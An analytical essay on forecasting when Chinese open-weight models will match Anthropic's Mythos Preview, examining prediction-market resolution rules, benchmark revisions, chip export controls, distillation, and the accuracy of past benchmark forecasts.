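On 18 April 2026, gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Amodei had predicted, in a statement shared on social media, that China would replicate the capabilities of Mythos within 12 months. The report is a weak source because the site produces its articles with the help of AI, and this one describes Mythos as an internal project that Anthropic had not publicly detailed, although the company had announced Mythos Preview eleven days earlier.

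If the statement is accurate, a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview by mid-April 2027. Amodei may have expected this to happen well before then. scaling01's line for all Chinese models gives about a 75% chance that one will reach that level by the deadline.

In June, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, predicted the first quarter of 2027, while Tang Jie, a founder of the rival company Z.ai, predicted an earlier date. Their exchange started from an estimate of seven months. Seven months from late June is late January 2027, which is within Musk's predicted quarter, but seven months from Mythos Preview's announcement is early November 2026.

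Z.ai had just released GLM-5.2, which people were comparing with Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), people by then disagreed mainly about how quickly China was catching up, not whether it was. Tang knew Z.ai's plans better than any outsider but also had a commercial reason to sound confident.

Musk's forecast will be wrong if a Chinese model first reaches the level of Mythos Preview before or after the quarter. Based on scaling01's line for all Chinese models, the probability that this happens within the quarter is about 60%. Based on the Moonshot line, it is only about 40%, with nearly all the remaining probability before New Year.

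### Two predictions that have come due

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, jokingly forecast about six months in advance that the lag on the Intelligence Index would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index.

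Judged by Raschka's 93 days, which come from a different index, the falling line was three months too short, and the steady lag that Dborin found across 18 benchmarks was about two months too long. (EconoTimes mistakes the 93 days for the time Kimi K3.1 Pro took to reach an American model's level, which was 64 days.)

A falling lag is hard to sustain because followers must keep advancing faster than leaders. To close a ten-month lag in two years, open-weight developers would have to cover 34 months of the leaders' progress in 24 months.

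Air Street Press (2025) summarized the other prediction as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." The full wording required a Chinese company to overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena (now called Arena) or Artificial Analysis. The *State of AI Report*, the annual review that contained the prediction, later graded it a hit. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) explains that Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development board in July.

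That grade is too generous. Before the grading, the team had described a stricter standard in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. It explicitly excluded a win on a narrow subtask and required the model to lead in broad ability and stay ahead after routine leaderboard updates. At the time, Chinese models were in the top five of the overall ranking, but none had taken and held first place.

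Kimi K3 narrowly beat Claude Fable 5 in front-end coding on Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The Decoder gives their ratings as 1,679 and 1,631. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would prefer Kimi K3's answer about 57% of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in Arena's broader text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had already replaced as Anthropic's flagship.

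Under the stricter standard, the prediction was a miss, or at best a partial success. The report counted only two of its ten predictions for the year as hits, so regrading this one would leave only one. The report also gives no probabilities for its predictions, so even its long-run record (33 hits in 69) can't show whether its team is well calibrated.

### Where Kimi K3.1 Pro stands

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, before publishing its weights. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with more post-training, which refines an existing model for particular tasks. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.4%.

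At release it also ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave its score as 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That 18-point gap is larger than the 11 to 12 points in EconoTimes, perhaps because the two articles compared different models or used different versions of the index.

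Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, but its improved successor scores ten points lower on the new version. This means nobody can check scaling01's July curves directly against the current scores. Still, a gap of 11 to 18 points on any version of the index makes it very unlikely that Moonshot will overtake Anthropic in February.

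Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Mythos Preview also depends on the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index that Raschka used, and Claude Fable 5 is almost level with Mythos Preview on the ECI. By this measure, a Chinese model passed roughly the level of Mythos Preview 199 days after the April announcement. Amodei's forecast would then be correct, and Musk's predicted date would be too late.

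The ECI forecast was lower, at about 159 for Kimi K3.1 Pro if Moonshot had improved at its usual pace since Kimi K3. On 1 December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* still predicted a Chinese model as good as Mythos within months. Three days later, Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the ECI consistently showed China nowhere close to catching up.

If no Chinese model had reached 161 by 5 December, that would be only weak evidence against scaling01's dates for Moonshot and Z.ai, because the bands around those dates implied about a 26% chance that each developer would reach 161 by then.

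### When the supply of chips or training data changes

scaling01 fitted the lines to a period when Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips abroad and train on the outputs of American models. Both have since become harder. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires overseas data centres to have a licence before they provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

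Z.ai had planned to launch GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, defences against distillation contributed to the delay, and the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing, much smaller model.

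Moonshot could face a longer delay. According to the same report, the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then come out around mid-2027 instead of around January. These estimates come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's is for the worst case.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that defences against distillation mainly slow the post-training of intermediate models. Limits on computing power would instead slow pretraining, the long and expensive stage that builds a flagship model's basic abilities.

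Kimi K3.1 Pro may show how much an intermediate release can gain from distillation. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* repeats a report by The Information that Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train the model. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in the earlier Kimi K3. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data taken from its models by 90% to 99%. But Reuters' source said that Moonshot had switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, so the loss of training data is smaller than Anthropic's figure.

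The chip rule won't affect all Chinese developers equally. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems that use its chips, although Triolo said China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. A forecast for Moonshot therefore needs a larger correction than one for the first Chinese developer to reach 161.

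The size of the correction depends on when progress slows. Suppose the Chinese trend continues at half its old pace, as it would if releases came half as often and each brought the same improvement. If the slowdown began on 19 November, the central date would move from 7 March to 23 June 2027, just outside scaling01's 90% band. But data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain licences. If the slowdown began then, the date would move only to 25 March.

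The earlier slowdown would reduce the chance of meeting Amodei's mid-April deadline from about 75% to 21%. If that slowdown and the old trend were equally likely, the chance would be 48%.

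## How questions about matching a model are worded and resolved

Musk and Tang predicted when China would match Mythos Preview but did not name a test, so people can dispute who was right. A forecasting question avoids most of that dispute through its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the outcome. It also needs a resolution window, the period in which an event must happen, or be reported, to count. Small differences in wording can still reverse the answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, people who had bet on a public release of Mythos won on one site and lost on another.

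### The market on a model as good as Mythos Preview

In Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available*, traders bet on the month when the public would get a model as good at programming as Mythos Preview. A model qualified if it matched or beat Mythos Preview on at least three of five benchmarks. One was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Mythos Preview had scored 82.0%. The other four were versions of the software repair test SWE-bench, so the five benchmarks were far from independent. On these, Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% for Verified, 87.3% for Multilingual, 77.8% for Pro and 59.0% for Multimodal.

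Only scores on a benchmark's official leaderboard counted, not figures that developers published themselves. The model also had to be open to users in the United States without a waiting list. The question resolved to the month the model was released, even if the leaderboard accepted its score much later. Delays on the leaderboard therefore didn't change the answer, but they could leave a month undecided after it had ended. Traders still gave April a 2% chance on 9 May, which could have been reasonable because the leaderboard might still have accepted a score for a model released in April.

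As an exception, the market would settle immediately, without any scores, if Anthropic publicly released Mythos Preview or a model it presented as an equal or better successor. The price for each month therefore combined forecasts of when a rival would catch up and when Anthropic would stop restricting its own model.

### What the monthly prices implied

Two price lists survive from before the outcome, one from 19 April and one that Manifold showed on 9 May. A month's hazard is its share divided by the combined share of that month and all later months. The April list gives June a hazard of 32/(32 + 13 + 10 + 7 + 8 + 14), or 38%.

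| Month | Share, 19 April | Share, 9 May | Hazard, 19 April | Hazard, 9 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| May | 12% | 4% | 13% | 4% |
| June | 32% | 20% | 38% | 21% |
| July | 13% | 12% | 25% | 16% |
| August | 10% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| September | 7% | 8% | 24% | 15% |
| October | 8% | 8% | 36% | 18% |
| November or later | 14% | 37% | – | – |

The shares for July to October hardly changed, but the hazards for those months fell by a third or more. Traders in May thought a match was much less likely in any given month, which the shares don't show because more probability was still left to distribute. The median date moved from early July to about 11 September.

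If traders had ruled out April and left their other opinions alone, June would have risen to 33% and "November or later" to 15%, so the passage of time doesn't explain the change. One likely reason is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released between the two dates. Its SWE-bench Pro score of 58.6%, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, was 19 points below the market's threshold.

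Differences of a few points are weak evidence, because Manifold uses play money and its markets are often small. A related Manifold market, *Claude Fable released by June 17?*, had only 16 traders. Real-money markets can also be small. In a Polymarket contract on the next Mythos-class model, traders exchanged $21 in a day, and only $822 was available to trade against, according to *Next Mythos-Class Model released by September 15, 2026?* on Orrery, a site that tracks these markets. Orrery treats prices as unreliable when less than $1,000 is available.

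A larger market on Polymarket allows a rough check. In early May, Papermarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* showed Polymarket traders giving Anthropic a 21% chance of releasing Mythos to the public by 30 June, after $78,161 of trading in that contract. Manifold's prices of 9 May add up to 26% for the same deadline. If Anthropic's release and a rival's match were independent, the chance of a rival's match would be about 6% (1 − 0.74/0.79). Most of Manifold's June price apparently reflected traders' expectations about Anthropic's release policy.

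### Anthropic settled the question itself

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Nolan (2026) described it in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* as the first widespread release from the Mythos class, while the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Under Manifold's exception, the market's answer is June 2026. This answer is inferred from the rules rather than taken from a recorded settlement, because both price lists predate the release.

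No rival was close to settling the market first, and even Fable 5's scores could not have settled it that day. The evaluation service Vals gave the model 95% on SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, but Vals does not run that benchmark's official leaderboard. The SWE-bench Pro score came from Anthropic. Agentpedia listed a score for Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the market required version 2.0.

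For a question with several possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every answer. The April prices score 0.54 and the May prices 0.81, while an equal chance for each of the eight answers would score 0.88. Between April and May, the traders moved away from the right answer, and their final prices were only slightly better than guessing. These scores are weak evidence of how well they forecast rivals, because the market ended before any rival had matched Mythos Preview.

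The market also counted the first date on which a model became available, and this mattered within days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled the model for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). A question about whether the public had access to such a model on 30 June would have resolved to no.

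### One release, opposite outcomes

Several other markets depended on the same release.

| Market | What counted | Outcome for June |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, coding model | a successor that Anthropic presents as at least equal | June (inferred) |
| Manifold, monthly releases | Mythos or any variant | Yes |
| Polymarket | a public model named Mythos or officially described as Mythos-class | Yes |
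| Kalshi | a public model called Mythos | No |

Polymarket traders who bet on a Claude Mythos release won because Anthropic described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* reproduces the market's rule. Under an earlier, narrower version, in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, the model had to be named Claude Mythos or confirmed to be the one described in a March leak. Traders could then have argued about whether Fable 5, which shares a base model with Mythos 5, was the model described in the leak.

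On Kalshi, the outcome depended on the model's name. According to Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, traders gave a public release of Mythos before 2027 a 90% chance the day before the release. After the announcement, that price fell to 28%, and the price for a release before August fell 82 points to 7%, Octagon AI (2026) reported. The traders had correctly expected a powerful public model soon, but Anthropic gave it a different name than they expected. Solflare's copy of the rules names OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, which is presumably a mistake.

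In September, Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 settled Kalshi's market on the next Mythos-class model as a yes, while the market on a public model called Mythos stayed open (Hari, 2026, *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*). Hari estimated an 85% chance of another Mythos-class release before January and a 25% chance that the public version would carry the Mythos name. Multiplying these gives a 21% chance of both. When a question depends on a label, forecasters can use the same method, multiplying the chance of the event by the chance that it will fit the wording.

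The creator of Manifold's *June 2026 AI model releases* had to settle the naming problem while people were trading, ruling on 8 June that Claude Fable counted as a variant of Mythos. Traders also argued over MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7 Plus, because the Qwen announcement seemed to be dated 31 May. One trader said Qwen3.7 Plus had come out 16 hours after M3, which the creator had already counted as a June release, and attributed the date to time zones. Both models eventually counted. The coding market avoided this problem by specifying a time zone.

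Broad labels can also mislead people who later use the results as data. In the same monthly market, the answer "Kimi K3 (or any Kimi model)" resolved to yes for June, although Moonshot did not release Kimi K3 until 16 July.

### Other ways to ask who is ahead

A question about which company leads on a fixed date is easy to resolve but reveals little about lags. In Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab*, forecasters predicted which company's public model would have the highest score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They gave OpenAI 39%, Anthropic 32% and Google DeepMind 24%. A company that led throughout December and lost the lead on New Year's Eve would have counted the same as one that had never led. The result also doesn't show whether the second-place company was a day or a year behind.

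A question about the highest score reached before a date doesn't depend on the standings on a single day, because the highest score so far can't fall. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered four tests up to September 2026 and had 143 forecasters. The values stand at 91 for ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 for OSWorld Verified (computer use) and 81.9 for the Vals Index. Metaculus annulled the fourth part, on FrontierMath Tier 4, so forecasts on it count as neither right nor wrong. These questions measure how far the frontier has moved, but a question about catching up also has to specify which developer must reach the score.

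A stricter design requires a lead to last. In *By what date will OpenAI release a model*, from the forecasting service FutureSearch, the model must lead on most major benchmarks for at least four weeks. FutureSearch put the median date at 31 March 2028, with a 10% chance by mid-January 2027 and at least a 10% chance that it never happens. In a second forecast, it put the chance at 9% by the end of 2026, 46% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030.

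Going four weeks without being matched seems to be a smaller obstacle than FutureSearch assumes, since other developers matched only two of the thirteen ECI records set since September 2024 within that time. Leading on more than half of the major benchmarks at once is probably harder, and it is also the vaguest condition. The outcome could depend on which benchmarks the judge considers major, and on whether people "widely" regard the model as a step change. The four-week rule also delays settlement, since nobody can know before mid-January whether a model released on 20 December has qualified.

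Fixing the developer and size of the model helps separate better methods from bigger models. Metaculus' *When will 75% accuracy be reached on LAB-Bench Cloning Scenarios* requires a model from Anthropic on the scale of Claude Opus 4. LAB-Bench tests practical biology, and this part of it covers planning DNA cloning. A much larger Anthropic model that reached 75% would not count.

However, outsiders may be unable to check a model's scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 62 AI systems and found no published estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those from 2026. A question about scale therefore needs a rule for how the judge should resolve it if the developer doesn't publish the model's scale.

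Monthly markets on the best model attract more money and give forecasters frequent results. In mid-June, traders gave Anthropic a 92% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, in a market with $1.96 million of trading, according to Polymarket Explorer. The same page shows Claude Opus 4.6 priced at 100% to be the best model on 13 June, four days after Anthropic released Fable 5. An older model can evidently stay first in the ranking that settles a market while a newer one leads most other tests.

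### When the test changes

FrontierMath changed while the Metaculus question was open. On 11 May, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* followed on 12 June, after 135 problems were corrected and 12 others removed, together 42% of the original 350. This is the most likely reason the question was annulled, since record scores on the old and new problems are different measures.

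The errors may also have made an earlier question almost impossible to resolve as yes. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had 293 forecasters and resolved as no. The forecasters listed an error rate of probably 10% as one factor, which would still allow a score of 90%. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If none of those could have earned a point, the maximum score would have been 57%. The actual maximum was probably higher, since some faulty problems may still have had correct answers on file.

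Question writers differ on what to do when a benchmark is updated. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the judge switches to the updated version if its difficulty is comparable. Another Manifold market, on reaching 80%, counts only scores on the original FrontierMath. Switching changes what people were forecasting, but a question tied to the original may be hard to resolve if people stop testing new models on it.

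A forecaster can't always convert a threshold from one version of a benchmark to the next. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's test of task length and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. Detecting a difference half that size would take roughly 31 models. It is safer to rerun the reference model on the new version and require the rival to match the new score.

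### Closed leaderboards, different set-ups and ties

In the coding market, a model had to match Mythos Preview's scores on at least three of five leaderboards, or on every active leaderboard if fewer than three remained. Suppose a rival has a 70% chance of matching each score, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting the requirement is 84% with five active leaderboards, 65% with four, and 34% with three, where it must match every score. The chance then rises to 49% with two and 70% with one. Leaderboard closures could therefore have changed the probability by as much as 50 points without any change in the rival's ability.

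One model can have several scores on a test even if the test doesn't change. In Agentpedia's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although they share a base model. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in 20.9% of the trials. A question with a threshold of 86% would have to specify whether safeguards should be on.

The people running the test can also change its settings. Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025 but reran only some of the recent, strong ones, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Technical failures can affect scores too. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, which were usually marked wrong as a result. Grok 4 scored 2%, but those eight problems were worth almost 17 percentage points.

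Amin (2026) notes in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that developers report most frontier scores themselves and that independent checks come weeks to months later. Excluding developers' figures, as the coding market did, makes the result more trustworthy but can leave the judge with no score to use. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders argued over a 32% score that OpenAI had obtained with its own set-up. One thought Epoch AI's set-up might understate the model's ability, while another saw no reason to trust a company's internal numbers.

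Reports of the same result can also differ. The Decoder gave Fable 5's SWE-bench Pro score as 80.3%, but Agentpedia gives 80.0% and assigns 80.3% to Mythos 5. Two days after the release, Anthropic corrected several figures in its *System Card* (2026) that had been labeled Mythos instead of Fable. On one hacking test, each developer's scores come from different tasks, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so those scores can't show that one company has matched another.

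Ties are most likely when a test has few problems or the leading models have similar scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI later found a grading error and credited GPT-5 Pro with another problem. Amin found the top five models within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, or six or seven of its 500 problems.

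"Equals or exceeds" covers a tie with a fixed threshold, but a question about the highest score also needs a rule for shared first place. Questions also need to account for rounding. A single run on 500 problems can't produce Mythos Preview's 93.9%, because 469 correct answers make 93.8% and 470 make 94.0%, so a rival with one run on the leaderboard would have needed 470 to reach that score.

### What a reporting delay costs

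The time it takes for a score to appear varies. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) listed a Fable 5 result five days after the model's release, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro still had no ECI score more than a month after its release. Corrections can also be slow. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath came 32 days after its warning about the benchmark, so a 30-day question that opened just after the warning would have closed before any corrected score existed.

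The effect of a reporting delay depends on which date must fall within the window. If only the release must, as in the coding market, a delay postpones settlement but doesn't exclude any models. If only the report must, the range of eligible release dates effectively moves earlier, because scores for older models can arrive in time to count. If both must, the range shrinks.

Suppose the reporting delay averages m days and follows the constant-hazard formula. A model that comes out t days before the deadline then has a chance of 1 − exp(−t/m) of getting its score in time. Adding up these chances over a window of W days gives the number of usable days:

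W − m(1 − exp(−W/m)).

For a 30-day window and an event with a 20% chance of happening in that time, the results are:

| Average delay | Usable days | Chance that the event counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29 | 19% |
| 5 days | 25 | 17% |
| 14 days | 18 | 12% |
| 30 days | 11 | 8% |

A two-week reporting delay removes about 47% of a 30-day window but only 4% of a one-year window. A forecaster who divides an annual probability into months without checking the reporting rule will therefore be too confident about short questions.

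### A question that avoids these faults

FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) suits a question about open-weight models because Epoch AI runs the test itself. Fable 5 scored 88%, or 36 of the 41 private problems, while Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier. The question below gives Epoch AI three months after the release window to publish scores, which delays resolution but means fewer releases are scored too late to count. With an average publication delay of 30 days, about 17% of qualifying releases would miss the deadline without the extra time, compared with less than 1% with it.

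*Will an open-weight model released from 1 January to 30 June 2027 match Claude Fable 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)?*

1. The model must solve at least 36 of the 41 private problems. Exactly 36 is enough.
2. The model may come from any developer except Anthropic, which made Fable 5, and OpenAI, which has access to some of the problems.
3. The release date is the first day, in Coordinated Universal Time, on which anyone can download the weights without approval. A later withdrawal does not change it.
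4. Only a complete run by Epoch AI counts, with one answer per problem and Epoch AI's standard settings on the day of the run. Developers' own scores do not count. If technical failures could change the outcome, Epoch AI must first repeat the affected problems.
5. Epoch AI must publish the score by 30 September 2027. The judge uses the scores on its website at the end of that day, including any corrections.
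6. If Epoch AI changes the problems or replaces the test, the model must score at least as high as Fable 5 on the same new version. If Epoch AI has not tested Fable 5 on the new version, the last published v2 scores decide.
7. The answer is yes if at least one eligible model meets these conditions, and no if Epoch AI has tested at least one eligible model and none does. The question is void if Epoch AI has tested no eligible model, or if an open-weight model released before 2027 turns out to have reached the threshold already.
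8. The organisers name the judge before trading opens, and the judge may not trade. The judge may clarify these rules but may not change the threshold, the eligible developers or the dates.

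## Long-range forecasts of benchmark scores, and what happened

A forecast of when a trailing model will match the leader's benchmark score depends partly on how fast scores on that benchmark rise. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, several groups predicted scores, or the dates when a given score would be reached, months or years ahead. Most of these predictions were for the best AI system from any developer. Most can now be checked.

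### A virology test that models passed about five years early

The largest error was in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. One question was when a language model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

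The date mattered because the same experts thought this ability would be dangerous. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team. Someone who relied on the predicted date would have planned for the lower risk until 2030, even though the higher risk already applied by the experts' estimates.

Part of the error probably came from misjudging how well virologists and models already performed. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured the human baseline after collecting the forecasts. Respondents therefore apparently had to guess both how well a team of virologists would score and when a model would match that score. Anyone who overestimated the virologists, or who hadn't followed the latest models, would have given a late date even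 if they judged the pace of progress well.

Matching a team is slightly easier than outperforming it, but that difference can't explain an error of about five years. The biologists work outside AI research, but that can't fully explain the error either, because the generalist forecasters also gave dates around 2030 or later.

### From release date to benchmark score

A forecaster can also fit a curve to past results and extend it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this. Each starts from one of two facts about a model, its release date or the amount of computing power used to train it. The two simplest methods go straight from that input, x, to the benchmark score, y, using the same S-shaped function σ as the ECI:

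y = σ(ax + b).

The other four methods have two steps. They first predict a measure of general ability, z, and then convert it into a benchmark score:

z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f).

One measure of ability is the model's Elo rating, which Arena calculates from users' votes. The other is the first principal component of the benchmark scores, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models.

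For example, suppose the best Elo rating rises by 120 points a year and every 100 points add 1 to the log-odds of success on some test. If the best score is 50% today, it should be σ(1.2), or 77%, in a year and σ(2.4), or 92%, in two years.

Combining the two steps gives another S-shaped curve in x, so the second step doesn't allow any new shape, but it does allow the forecast to use more data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, because they wanted to forecast the best score at a given time. They fitted the S-curve to all models, so data from weaker models also helped to estimate how ability translates into scores.

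To see which method worked best, they took 38 models with results on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and the first three to predict the fourth. The typical errors for frontier models (root-mean-square, in percentage points) were:

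| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that forecasts from release date through Elo rating. It came second, but almost every public frontier model has an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component. The error of 9.5 points is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be, because some test periods were only two months long.

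Pimpale and colleagues then applied the method to AI agents, whose scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up they built, which provided a command line, Python and a file editor, and 62.2% with the best public set-up. They therefore made one forecast for simple agents and another for the best ones.

The other two tests were Cybench, with 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, the agent's starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

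| Test | Forecast for simple agents, January 2026 | Forecast for the best agents, January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The best scores don't show whether the forecasts for simple agents were accurate, since checking those forecasts would require running newer models in the same simple set-up.

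The RE-Bench miss also looks worse than it was. The forecast used METR's results for eight models, and METR had put little effort into getting the best performance out of them. The score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's and covers only five of the seven problems.

The Cybench forecasts show a similar weakness in the method. In early 2025 few people had tried to build good agents for Cybench, so the forecasts for simple and highly tuned agents differed by only 11 points. A curve fitted to those results can't account for how much harder people will try later. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them mostly to models that came out before reasoning models became widespread.

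The forecast of when the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified was more accurate. It put the date around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, according to a discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. The forecast was therefore about a month early, or three months early if only publicly available models count, since Claude Fable 5 came out in June. The January score fell below a smooth curve and the April score above it, as one would expect when scores rise in steps.

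The forecast for RE-Bench was that agents would reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored more than 1, was released about 13 months before the central date. The interval included that release, but at almost eight years it was too wide to be useful for planning.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest covered the same three tests and two others. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

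| Test | Starting score given | Median forecast | Result | Share of the actual gain that the median predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls the combined forecast "about right on benchmarks". That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but generous for Cybench, where the median forecast missed by 20 points.

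Half of the Cybench error may come from the wrong starting score in the survey's materials. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, because its staff didn't know that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct starting score would have given 72%, which is 10 points too low. Epoch AI's analyst suggests the forecasts were also low because some respondents ignored the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

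A misleading starting score may also have contributed to the overly fast forecast. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, with a reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest didn't count that score because o3 had five attempts per problem and the question allowed only one. The best eligible score that December was 62%. Some respondents started from about 72% and argued that scores would soon be close to the maximum. Others still used 55%, which pulled the median down.

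Faulty problems probably did not keep scores at 81%. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems in its own runs. The forecast was 7 points too high at the end of the year, but Mythos Preview passed the predicted 88% only 97 days later.

The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks, because its overall median of 40% combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The later group had reacted to OpenAI's score of about 24%, but Epoch AI's own runs decided the result, and o3 reached at most 18.7% in those. The analyst who wrote up the survey had made the same mistake, expecting a score clearly above 50%.

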